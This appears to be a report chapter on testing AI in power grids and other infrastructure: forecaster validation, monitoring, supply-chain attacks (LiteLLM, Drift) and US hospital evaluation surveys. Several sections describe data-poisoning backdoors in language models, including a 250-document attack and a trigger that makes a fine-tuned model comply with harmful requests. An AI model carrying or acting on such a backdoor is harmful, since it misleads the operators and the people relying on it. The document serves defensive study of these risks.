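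A language-model assistant needs other tests. Staff can plant a harmless instruction in a test document and see whether the assistant follows it. In Knuckey's column, an executive at the supplier GlobalLogic also recommends asking the same question many times, because control rooms need consistent answers. But an assistant that gives the same wrong voltage limit 50 times would pass that test, so staff also have to check the answers against the manual.

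### Parallel running and staged release

A forecaster can pass every test on stored data and still be useless if its weather file arrives at seven and the schedule closes at six. The operator therefore runs the new forecaster beside the old one for a year on live data, while staff continue to schedule from the old one. The new forecast has to arrive on time on at least 363 mornings out of 365, with no more failure days than the old forecast. The trial covers only one winter, though, which may be mild. It also can't show whether staff will trust the new forecast too much, because they aren't relying on it yet.

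Grid operators also use parallel running for non-AI software, which gives an idea of the work involved. CAISO, the Californian grid operator, began running a new day-ahead market system in parallel in February 2026, before its planned launch in May. In *Parallel operations another milestone on the way to EDAM go live*, CAISO's chief information and technology officer, Abdul-Rahman (2026), calls the scale of the effort enormous.

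After the parallel run, the example operator schedules from the new forecast in one of its five zones. Staff can see the old forecast beside it and can switch back within minutes. If three months pass without trouble, they extend the new forecast to the other zones. A small release limits the damage from a mistake, but it can also hide the mistake. If the forecast is 5% too low in a zone with 4,000 megawatts of demand, the shortfall is 200 megawatts, which the reserve easily covers. The same error in all five zones would use up the whole reserve.

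### Monitoring and retesting

After release, staff compare each forecast with actual demand. An alarm sounds if the average error over 14 days exceeds 3.5%, or if the old and new forecasts differ by more than 1,000 megawatts.

A sudden change is easy to notice. Weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, when the pandemic changed how people used electricity. At the example operator, a fall of that size would leave an unadjusted forecast about 2,000 megawatts too high at the peak, and the alarm would sound within days. Gradual drift takes much longer to detect. If the average error starts at 2% and grows by a tenth of a percentage point a week, the alarm does not sound for 15 weeks. Walter and colleagues find it hard to say when an operator should retrain a model or switch to a backup, and note that alarms help only if staff are available to act on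 them.

Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone contains it. This includes the time staff take to confirm the alarm, understand it and get approval to act. If an alarm sounds at 5 a.m. and nobody with authority to switch forecasts arrives until 8, the operator is exposed for three hours however good its detector is. Staff can practise the switch and time it.

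Every update needs new tests, whether it changes the network, a software library or the weather supplier. The example operator retrains weekly, so it can't run each version in parallel for a year. Instead, it saves the past test days, extreme cases and attacks as a set of tests that runs automatically, and a person looks at any version that fails. Some suppliers retrain much more often. The co-founder of the forecasting company Amperon told the trade publication Utility Dive that the company's short-term modelling runs every hour and retrains continuously. If each hourly run produced a new version, there would be 8,760 versions a year.

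Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. If the staff try 50 versions on the same 300 days and keep the best one, part of its success will be luck, so they need to add new days regularly.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the network gets through its 300 test days without a failure. If it really fails on a share *p* of days, the chance of *n* clean days is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

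$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 tests the bound is 1%, which means that a network that failed on more than 1% of days would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300.

A 1% failure rate still means failures on three or four days a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the operator would need 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years of daily forecasts. A single failure in 300 days would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

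The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Days in the same heatwave are not, because a network that performs well on one day will probably perform well on the next. If the operator had tested 300 consecutive days, and weather came in spells of about five days, it would have had closer to 60 independent tests and a bound of 5%. This is another reason to choose every sixth day. Because the network is retrained every year, the result describes the training method over five years rather than one fixed version of the network.

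The test days also have to represent the days on which the operator will use the forecast. Severe cold might account for only 3 of the 300. Even if the network passes on all three, those results alone are compatible with a failure rate in severe cold of up to 63%, so the test provides little evidence of how well the network performs in those conditions.

The assumption that tests are representative does not hold against an attacker. The 1% bound applies to the average failure rate over ordinary days, but an attacker looks for the worst input within reach. Suppose one in a million of the possible temperature changes causes a failure. Someone who tried 300 at random would have about a 0.03% chance of finding one, but an attacker who can calculate the network's sensitivities can use them to search for one directly. Adversarial tests are more informative because the tester also searches for inputs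 that cause failures. If 300 attacked days produce no failure, the 1% bound applies to that method of attack on similar days, but a better method may still succeed.

The 1% bound can be correct and still give no protection against a backdoor. If the trigger almost never occurs by chance, the network will fail on fewer than 1% of ordinary days, but an attacker can supply the trigger deliberately. Staff can't test every possible trigger. If each of a day's 24 temperatures could take 100 values, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations. Searches can find some kinds of backdoor, but finding none doesn't rule out the other kinds. An operator therefore also needs to control who can change the model and its training data, and to limit the harm if the model goes wrong.

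### What operators have documented

The most candid public account comes from PJM, where volunteers began experimenting with machine learning in 2019 alongside their regular jobs. They built a model to forecast net interchange, the balance of power that PJM exchanges with neighbouring grids. The model did exceptionally well in tests for certain connections, and PJM planned to deploy it. But Walter and colleagues report that nobody was assigned to evaluate and maintain it, so PJM ended the project. That was probably the right decision, because PJM would otherwise have been running a live forecast that nobody maintained.

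A model that flagged unusual bids in one of PJM's markets had the same staffing problem. Changes in the market data also broke its dashboards, and staff had no agreed procedure for following up an alert. PJM had more success with a chatbot that searches its manuals. It gave the chatbot to a limited group of staff for several months before judging it imperfect but promising.

PJM staff also tested a method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency, after a 2022 storm caused 16 transmission outages that were too complicated for PJM's usual tools. The method passed its tests, but participants in an internal discussion concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it. This seems sensible, because past storms can't represent every future one.

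Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, spent five years on research before putting its neural load forecaster into service in October 2023, according to the news site Verdict. It kept its older models running alongside the new one so that staff could investigate large differences between the forecasts. In a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the oldest model, a conventional one, predicted a typical drop in demand that did not come, and an operator had to intervene. Infrastructure operators should therefore test their old forecasting models as strictly as new ones.

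The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utility industry, lets anyone try its assistant for grid alarms. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) also describes trials of an AI tool that checks protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment, and a competition to schedule power stations using data from the Irish power system. EPRI ranks the competing models by accuracy. A shared test lets an operator compare methods cheaply, but it doesn't replace local evaluation, since a model that suits the Irish grid may not suit another one. EPRI also claims that the alarm assistant's design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers). Outsiders can at least probe this very strong claim on the trial version.

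These accounts are mostly about accuracy and usefulness, but there is some evidence of security testing. An executive at Bidgely, which analyses household energy use, told Utility Dive that utilities have begun penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, to check that their data are safe in Bidgely's systems. Such a test can show whether an intruder could steal meter readings, but not whether altered readings would mislead the model. Operators may also attack their own models without publishing the results, which they have good reason to keep private.

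Advice on testing is easier to find than evidence that operators have done it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. A white paper like this can guide operators that want to test, but it doesn't show that any have done so. Stewart and colleagues recommend months of "shadow mode", but their recommendation isn't evidence that operators have tried it either.

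### Research conditions and operating conditions

Thapa and colleagues argue that researchers develop many methods for securing AI under conditions that operators rarely have. Researchers typically run repeatable experiments offline on a model they can inspect, and limit in advance what the attacker can do. Operators have to keep the service running, often with old equipment, incomplete measurements and a supplier's product that they can't inspect. They get few chances to test and little time to intervene when something goes wrong.

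This affects which tests and defences an operator can use. Thapa and colleagues say a method is hard to deploy if it has requirements such as full access to the model, large amounts of labelled data, intrusive testing or frequent retraining. If the example operator bought its forecast as an online service, its staff could run only black-box attacks on it, and only if the supplier allowed them. The supplier might also change the model during the test without the staff knowing.

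The argument rests on a qualitative review of 226 documents. Thapa and colleagues present it as an account of how the mismatch arises, not how common it is, so we can't use it to estimate how many operators face these obstacles. The obstacles also vary with the component. Staff can use stored data to test a forecaster built in-house, much as a researcher would, without affecting the grid, but a sealed controller on a running pump is much harder to test.

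### Test copies and digital twins

An operator that can't experiment on its live system can use a copy. Physical test beds, such as the water plants in Singapore, use real pumps and controllers, but they are expensive and much smaller than a city's network. A digital twin is a software model of a particular plant or network, which the operator keeps up to date with measurements from the real one. Staff can use it to simulate a storm, an attack and a failed power line in one afternoon without risk to customers.

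Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents the National Laboratory of the Rockies' work on digital twins for control rooms, along with an alarm tool that runs an AI model on the operator's premises. According to Energy Central, an industry website, researchers on the laboratory's eGridGPT project propose using a digital twin to validate an AI assistant's output. For example, if the assistant suggested disconnecting a power line, the simulation could calculate, before an engineer acted, whether the remaining lines would overload.

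GlobalLogic has demonstrated something similar on a simulated substation that is still in development. Knuckey reports that an operator told the AI to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment, and the AI refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. The software had taken the rule from the utility's written procedures. The demonstration is encouraging, but the supplier chose the example, and one correct refusal is weak evidence of how often the system would get such rules wrong.

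A digital twin can also repeat the mistakes of the real system. If both take readings from the same corrupted sensor, an unsafe action may look safe in the simulation. The twin may also leave out whatever its builders didn't know about, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather. Thapa and colleagues want test environments to include old equipment, suppliers' components, the operator's actual procedures and realistic limits on response times. This would make the results more useful but the tests more expensive.

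Testing on a copy largely avoids interrupting service, but it helps much less when a product is opaque. An operator could run a supplier's sealed model on a digital twin for months and learn a great deal about its behaviour, but still not know what data the developer trained it on or whether it contains a backdoor.

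## What does an operator take on trust with a third-party model?

The regional grid operator in the forecasting example trained its own network, so its staff knew which data went into it. Few operators could train a large language model. If this operator wants an assistant that answers maintenance engineers' questions from its manuals, it will almost certainly use a third-party model, meaning one that somebody else trained. It can send questions to a model on the supplier's computers, download a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and run the model itself, or buy a product with a model inside.

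### Online service, downloaded weights or finished product

| | Online service | Downloaded weights | Model inside a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can inspect | Answers to its own questions, and whatever the supplier publishes | The weights and any code that comes with them, but seldom the training data | What the product displays, and whatever the supplier agrees to disclose |
| Who can change the model | The supplier, at any time | The operator, or an intruder who can write to its storage | The supplier, through updates |
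| If the supplier alters it | Answers may change overnight | Nothing changes until the operator downloads the new version | Behaviour changes when the update arrives |
| If the supplier withdraws it | The assistant stops | The copy still works but gets no more fixes | The feature may stop, or stay without fixes |

When an operator uses an online service, its engineers' questions and the passages retrieved from its manuals leave its network. Thapa and colleagues warn that language models can memorise operational details such as network layouts and may later reveal them if those details get into training data or logs. CISA suggests a data policy that specifies where the supplier stores the operator's data and how it may use that data.

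Some online suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which makes changes less sudden, but they eventually retire old versions. The operator then has to test the replacement before the old version is retired or do without the assistant. CISA also warns that a foreign supplier may have to act against the customer's interests if its own government directs it to. A service could therefore end for reasons that have nothing to do with the operator.

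Downloaded weights give the operator the most control. Staff can run the model without an internet connection, keep the same version for years and test it with white-box attacks. But they can't read the weights, which may be 13 billion numbers, the way they would read a program. Usually nobody has a duty to warn them about flaws, so they have to watch for reports about their model and replace it themselves.

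A model inside a product may run on the device, or the device may send data to another company's online model. If it does, that company can also change the model, and the operator may not know which company it is. CISA recommends asking suppliers where they host the models in their products and whether a product can work on the premises without a constant connection. A utility may keep a protective relay for 20 years, far longer than most online models last, so a buyer should find out what the relay does if its online model is shut down.

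CISA also mentions customisation, in which a supplier adapts an existing model to the operator's needs. This may suit the operator better, but it also gives an attacker another set of training data to tamper with.

### How a compromised component gets in

Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including data, weights, software libraries, cloud services and update channels. Attackers have four main routes through it.

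**Model files that run code.** Many models are distributed in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that installs malware, so an attack can happen as soon as an engineer loads the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and descriptions of them. But some models also come with their own Python code, and an engineer who runs it without reading it takes the same risk.

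An operator that deploys an AI assistant has to trust the software packages that split up documents, search them and send requests to the model. Each package may install others, so the operator can end up running code from people it has never heard of. An attacker who takes over one package can put malicious code into its next version.

An AI service often needs access to the operator's other systems, such as its customer database or ticketing software. Someone who steals the service's access keys can take data from those systems without accessing the model.

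A backdoor planted through poisoned training data is the hardest compromise for an operator to find, because the model file is safe to load, the software is genuine and the model passes ordinary tests.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers have usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, like the 10% in Jean and Kuniyilh's experiment. Earlier work on language models assumed an attacker controlled 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so even 0.1% would fill about 155,000 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each.

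Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed only 250 poisoned documents to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and partner universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

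The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

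The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. An operator whose model is fine-tuned on 100,000 old fault tickets therefore can't assume that the good tickets will cancel the effect of a few bad ones.

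The backdoor in the experiment made models produce gibberish, which a control-room engineer would notice. An attacker who wanted to damage a grid would need the model to give plausible but unsafe advice, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether more complex behaviour like this takes more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related test, they made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

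Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would need the developer to collect them and not filter them out. Getting the documents collected may not be hard, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Many commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the result may or may not extend to them. The experiment suggests that a huge training set does not by itself protect a model, but it provides no estimate of how many released models contain backdoors.

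### Two thefts that left the models alone

In two recent incidents, attackers used AI software to steal credentials and had no need to change a model.

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers could connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, which many businesses use to store customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which are keys that let one service into another without a password. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an attacker it calls UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. We can't tell from that count how many of them, if any, ran infrastructure.

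A Drift customer could have tested the chat agent for months and found nothing wrong with its answers. After the breach, Google advised customers to review every service connected to Drift, replace their credentials and check them for signs of intrusion. An operator connecting a similar assistant can limit the damage from a breach by giving it access only to the records it needs.

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application use many AI models through one interface. The security company SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts its downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, an autonomous agent exploited a configuration mistake and stole one of Trivy's access tokens. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials, but not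 all at once, and some of the stolen access still worked. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that this let the attackers steal the project's credentials for PyPI, the public site from which Python users install packages. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM there, which were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. In one version, the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the library. SOCRadar reports that engineers caught the attack because a bug in the malicious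 code crashed their machines, so it might otherwise have lasted much longer.

Security researchers matched about 434,000 files from the stolen data to roughly 2,500 organisations, including several infrastructure operators. SOCRadar's list of high-confidence matches includes the energy company Fortum, Krungthai Bank, the telecoms companies BT, Orange and Vodafone, the railway company Deutsche Bahn and the London Stock Exchange Group. A match means a stolen file seems to come from that company's software-building systems. CloudSEK (2026), a security company that published its own list, stresses that being on it doesn't prove a breach. These operators were probably exposed, but the matches don't show that anyone used their secrets or reached the equipment that runs a grid or a railway.

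Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026), the organisation concerned had insisted that it had replaced them.

Evidence of harm is firmer outside infrastructure. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. SOCRadar reports that the European Union's cybersecurity service blamed the Trivy stage for a break-in at a European Commission cloud account, in which intruders took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

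SOCRadar checked the dates for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. At most 103 could have been exposed through LiteLLM alone, and an operator on the list may never have used it. Some coverage therefore overstates LiteLLM's part, including a Help Net Security report in which a co-founder of Hudson Rock, one of the firms that analysed the files, said the 40-minute window led to all of the data being stolen. The incident is better evidence of weak security in software building than of a danger specific to AI. That weakness still matters to an operator with an AI component, since AI libraries go through the same build systems as other software.

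### What signatures, lists, scans and contracts can show

An operator can ask a supplier for several kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the file is safe and the model behaves well |
| AI bill of materials | Which models, data sets and software the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete and the items are sound |
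| File scan | The scanner found no known malware or unsafe instructions | New malware, and backdoors in the weights |
| Supplier's test report | One version passed certain tests | Later versions, other attacks and local conditions |
| Contract terms | What the supplier has promised to do | Whether it will keep the promise, and whether the model works |

To sign a model, the supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. The operator computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one byte has changed since the signing, but it still passes if the supplier unknowingly signed a model that already had a backdoor.

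A signature might not have stopped the LiteLLM attack either. According to the project, the attackers bypassed its build system and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. If so, anyone who checked signatures could have spotted the fakes, provided the signing key was kept elsewhere. SOCRadar notes another account, in which the compromised build system published the packages itself. In that case, a build system that signed its output automatically would have signed the malicious versions too. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which are ready-to-run packages of the whole program.

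Comparing a package with its public source code is a stronger check than verifying its signature. LiteLLM did this for 20 earlier PyPI releases, and all of them matched. The same check would have exposed the malicious versions, because the attackers never changed the source code. Operators have no practical equivalent for the weights of a large model. Even with the training data, retraining the model would cost far too much and probably wouldn't produce exactly the same weights.

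The official LiteLLM Docker image escaped the attack because it specified exact versions of the packages it used. But a version label isn't always enough. The attackers changed 76 of the 77 version labels on one of Trivy's tools to point to malicious code, so users who asked for an old, trusted version could get the malicious one. A hash can't be redirected to different code, so an operator should record the hash of every model and library it approves.

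An AI bill of materials is most useful when someone discovers a problem in a component. Other AI tools, such as MLflow and CrewAI, could install LiteLLM as a dependency, so an operator might have had it without knowing. With a complete list, staff could search for the two malicious versions in minutes instead of writing to every supplier. Thapa and colleagues say the tools for producing these lists are still immature. CISA says the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so a list that meets only the minimum may not include the training data. A list of a finished product's components would also normally leave out Trivy, because Trivy was only used to build the product.

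Scanning is worthwhile for pickle files, where a scanner can look for instructions that don't belong in a model. It can't find a backdoor in the weights, because poisoned weights are still ordinary numbers. Scanners also need access to whatever they scan, and the malicious version of Trivy shows the risk of giving a scanner access to passwords as well. An operator should run its scanner on a machine that holds only the credentials the scanner needs.

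CISA recommends that operators carry out regular security audits or get proof that the AI vendor has done so. It also suggests finding out whether the vendor's tests covered dependencies such as operating-system versions and communication protocols. A useful report would give the model version, the test data, the attacks tried and the failures, because an operator can't tell what was tested from a statement that the model "passed security testing".

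An operator can use a contract to get information and time from the vendor, though the contract can't make the model safe. CISA wants vendors to tell customers about any discovery that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The grid operator could also ask for 90 days' notice of any change, the right to stay on the old version during that time, and help moving its data if the service closes. Open-source licences usually include no such terms, so an operator that downloads a free model or library mostly has to deal with problems and changes itself.

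### Who should do the testing?

Many small operators could reasonably argue that their supplier tests models better than they could. A large supplier can employ full-time specialists to attack its models, hear about problems from thousands of customers, and fix a fault for all of them at once. A water works with two IT staff will not find a backdoor that those specialists missed, and it may well make things worse if it assembles its own system from free components. The LiteLLM attack put people who installed the latest package themselves at risk, but customers of the project's cloud service and users of its official Docker image were safe.

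Trust in a specialist can also fail, as it did with Trivy, a security tool from a security company. But the bigger problem is that even an excellent supplier has not tested the model on this operator's equipment, documents and network. It doesn't know that a manual in the document store is ten years out of date, or that a contractor can edit it. Its accuracy tests also would not have revealed that the battery controller described earlier receives its data four seconds too late.

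The rule of three over *n* from the 300-day forecasting test shows how much it matters whether the supplier tested its model on equipment like the operator's. If the supplier asks the model 100,000 questions and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for questions like those is 0.003%, far lower than any small operator could establish itself. But if only 100 of those questions were about old relays like the operator's, the bound for those relays is 3%. If the operator asks 300 relay questions of its own and also finds no serious errors, its bound is 1%. A model that does well on 100,000 questions will probably do well on old relays too, but that can't be proven from the supplier's total.

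A small operator can manage a test of three hundred questions. If an engineer needs five minutes to put each question to the assistant and check the answer against the manual, the test takes 25 hours. The operator would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the supplier changes the model, so it has good reason to insist on notice of changes. It should probably leave the search for backdoors and software flaws to the supplier, ask for evidence that the supplier has done it, and spend its own hours on the equipment and documents that only it can test.

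## How much do practices differ between operators?

US hospitals provide the best evidence of how many operators do local evaluation. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology every year, and since 2023 it has asked what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own data. No other infrastructure sector appears to have a similar regular public survey. For other sectors, the evidence comes from cross-industry surveys, a regulators' survey of British finance, and accounts from individual operators.

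### How many US hospitals check their models

Many hospitals use software that reads a patient's pulse, temperature and test results and warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital can measure the software's accuracy on its own past patients by counting the sepsis cases it missed and the false alarms it raised. Staff can then check for bias by comparing those errors between groups, such as patients of different races.

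Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed hospitals' survey answers for the US health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health records, the system that holds patients' notes, results and prescriptions. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after installing them. Fewer had done these checks on all or most of their models.

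| Check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after installation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

By subtraction, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models, and far more didn't know. The chief information officer usually answers the survey, but only 41% of hospitals hold IT staff accountable for evaluating models, compared with 66% for a special committee and 60% for department heads. So a "don't know" on accuracy may mean that the intensive care unit tested its sepsis model and never told the IT department, or that nobody tested it. Either is a problem if the model starts to malfunction, because the people who would investigate don't know how it normally performs.

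From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals that had checked the accuracy of at least a few models rose only from 80% to 82%, while the share that had checked all or most rose from 63% to 71%. This suggests that hospitals already testing models extended their tests to more of them, but few others started testing. The two surveys didn't cover exactly the same hospitals, so some of the change could come from differences in who replied.

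These figures probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals evaluate their models. The hospitals report on themselves, and MedTech Dive notes that concern about biased algorithms may have led some to overstate their checks. The survey also sets no minimum standard for "evaluated", so a hospital that looked at 50 old records once and a hospital that tests every update on thousands of patients can both answer "all models".

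"Predictive AI" also includes older statistical formulas such as APACHE IV, a score for patients in intensive care. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 52% of hospitals had machine learning linked to their records and another 16% had only the older kind of model. About a quarter of the hospitals with linked predictive models therefore used no machine learning in them.

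Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to replies from the types of hospital that replied least, which corrects for differences in size or region but not in diligence. A hospital that has tested nothing may be less likely to answer a survey about testing. If the hospitals that didn't reply were as likely as the others to use AI but half as likely to check its accuracy, the national figure for accuracy checks would be about 54%, not 71%. Nobody knows whether the bias is that large.

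### One survey, two sets of figures

In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* analysis of the 2023 survey, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, as Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) reports. Chang and colleagues give 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias for the same year. Most news reports use the lower figures.

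The difference almost certainly comes from where each team drew the line. The federal figures for 2023 break down as follows:

| Check, 2023 | All or most models | Some or few models | Total | Nong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 80% | 61% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 73% | 44% |

Nong and colleagues' results match the "all or most" column exactly for bias and within two points for accuracy, and both analyses cover 1,696 hospitals that used models. Two members of that team later used an "all or most" cut-off with the 2024 survey. A separate team, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), used the same cut-off in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and got similar 2023 shares of 62.6% for accuracy and 45% for bias.

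If that is right, the common summary that 56% of hospitals don't evaluate their models for bias is wrong, because about half of those hospitals had evaluated some or a few of their models. The stricter measure is still more useful for security, because an attacker can choose a model that nobody checked. But a hospital that has tested three of its ten models is in a better position than one that has tested none, because it has staff who know how to test them.

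Researchers' choices also affect the 2024 figures. Everson and colleagues found that 65.6% of hospitals had checked all or most models for accuracy, about five points below the figure in the federal brief. Part of the gap may be because they included hospitals whose models aren't linked to the patient record, while the brief excluded them. A difference of a few points between two hospital studies is therefore weak evidence that practice has changed.

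Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three checks each hospital did on most or all of its models. About 47% did all three, 33% did none, and relatively few did one or two, so hospitals mostly seem either to have a routine for checking models or to lack one.

### Which hospitals check

Practices differ widely between groups of operators, which the averages do not show. The table gives the share of each group that used predictive AI in 2024 and the share of those users that had checked all or most of their models.

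| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

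These breakdowns can't use a looser measure than "all or most", although Chang and colleagues don't label them that way. All three size groups are below 82% for accuracy, so their average must be too. Weighting the groups by their number of AI users gives an average of 71%.

Belonging to a system, meaning a group of hospitals under common control, makes a much bigger difference than size. Medium-sized hospitals check their predictive AI as often as the largest, and small ones are only about ten points behind. Between 2023 and 2024, the share checking for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, which widened the gap from 22 points to 35. That gap is far too large to be chance. The fall among independents may be chance, because about 170 of those that replied in 2024 used predictive AI, which gives a margin of error of roughly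 seven points either way.

Some of the gap may come from the question's wording, which accepts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". If a system with 20 hospitals tests a sepsis model once, on patients from its main city hospital, all 20 can truthfully answer yes. That includes a small rural hospital that hasn't tested the model on its own patients and whose equipment and record-keeping may differ. For-profit hospitals give almost the same answer to all three questions, between 81% and 83%, possibly because a few large chains answered for all their hospitals, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

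Accuracy checks also varied by supplier. Among hospitals that use the leading brand of record system, 80% had checked all or most models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those that use other brands. A large city hospital may also belong to a hospital system and use the leading brand, and the breakdown doesn't separate the effects of these characteristics.

Independent hospitals and system members are about equally likely to be running predictive models without having reported checks on most of them. Independents that use models are less likely to report checking them, but far fewer independents use models at all. In the table, 37% of independents use predictive models and 59% of those haven't reported checking most of them, which is 22% of all independents. Among system members, 86% use models and 24% of those haven't reported checking most of them, which is 21% of all members. Since more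 than two-thirds of hospitals belong to systems, so do about two-thirds of the hospitals in this position, and a government that helped only independents would miss most of them.

### Bought models and models of unknown origin

Most hospitals with predictive AI depend on suppliers for at least part of it. In 2024, according to Chang and colleagues, 80% used models from the company that made their record system, 52% used models from another outside developer, and 50% used models they had developed themselves. The survey's "third-party" category includes only models from other outside developers, but models from the record-system company are also third-party in the sense that the hospital didn't train them.

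Many hospitals get predictive models from several sources. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, citing Nong and colleagues' study, reports that 26% of hospitals used all three sources in 2023, while 24% relied only on the maker of their record system. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally, so local evaluation is less common in the hospitals that know least about how their models were made. Nong told McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which may suit a very different group of patients from their own.

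Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who made their AI models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. That increase is suspiciously large for one year, and may partly reflect a change in how people answered the question. Even so, a hospital that can't name the developer can't ask it for a test report or find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects the hospital.

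Whether operators check a model also depends partly on what it does. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to evaluate them locally than those using them to automate billing. Billing was also the fastest-growing use in the federal figures, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI in a year. Some difference in effort is reasonable, because a billing error is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis. But a billing model still needs access to patient records, and an attacker who breaks into it may get that access too.

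### Generative AI has outrun the figures

These testing figures cover only predictive models. Hospitals have since rapidly adopted generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and replies to patients. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. Counting only tools linked to the patient record, use nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper describes use as having more than doubled, but that compares the 77% with the narrower 2024 figure.

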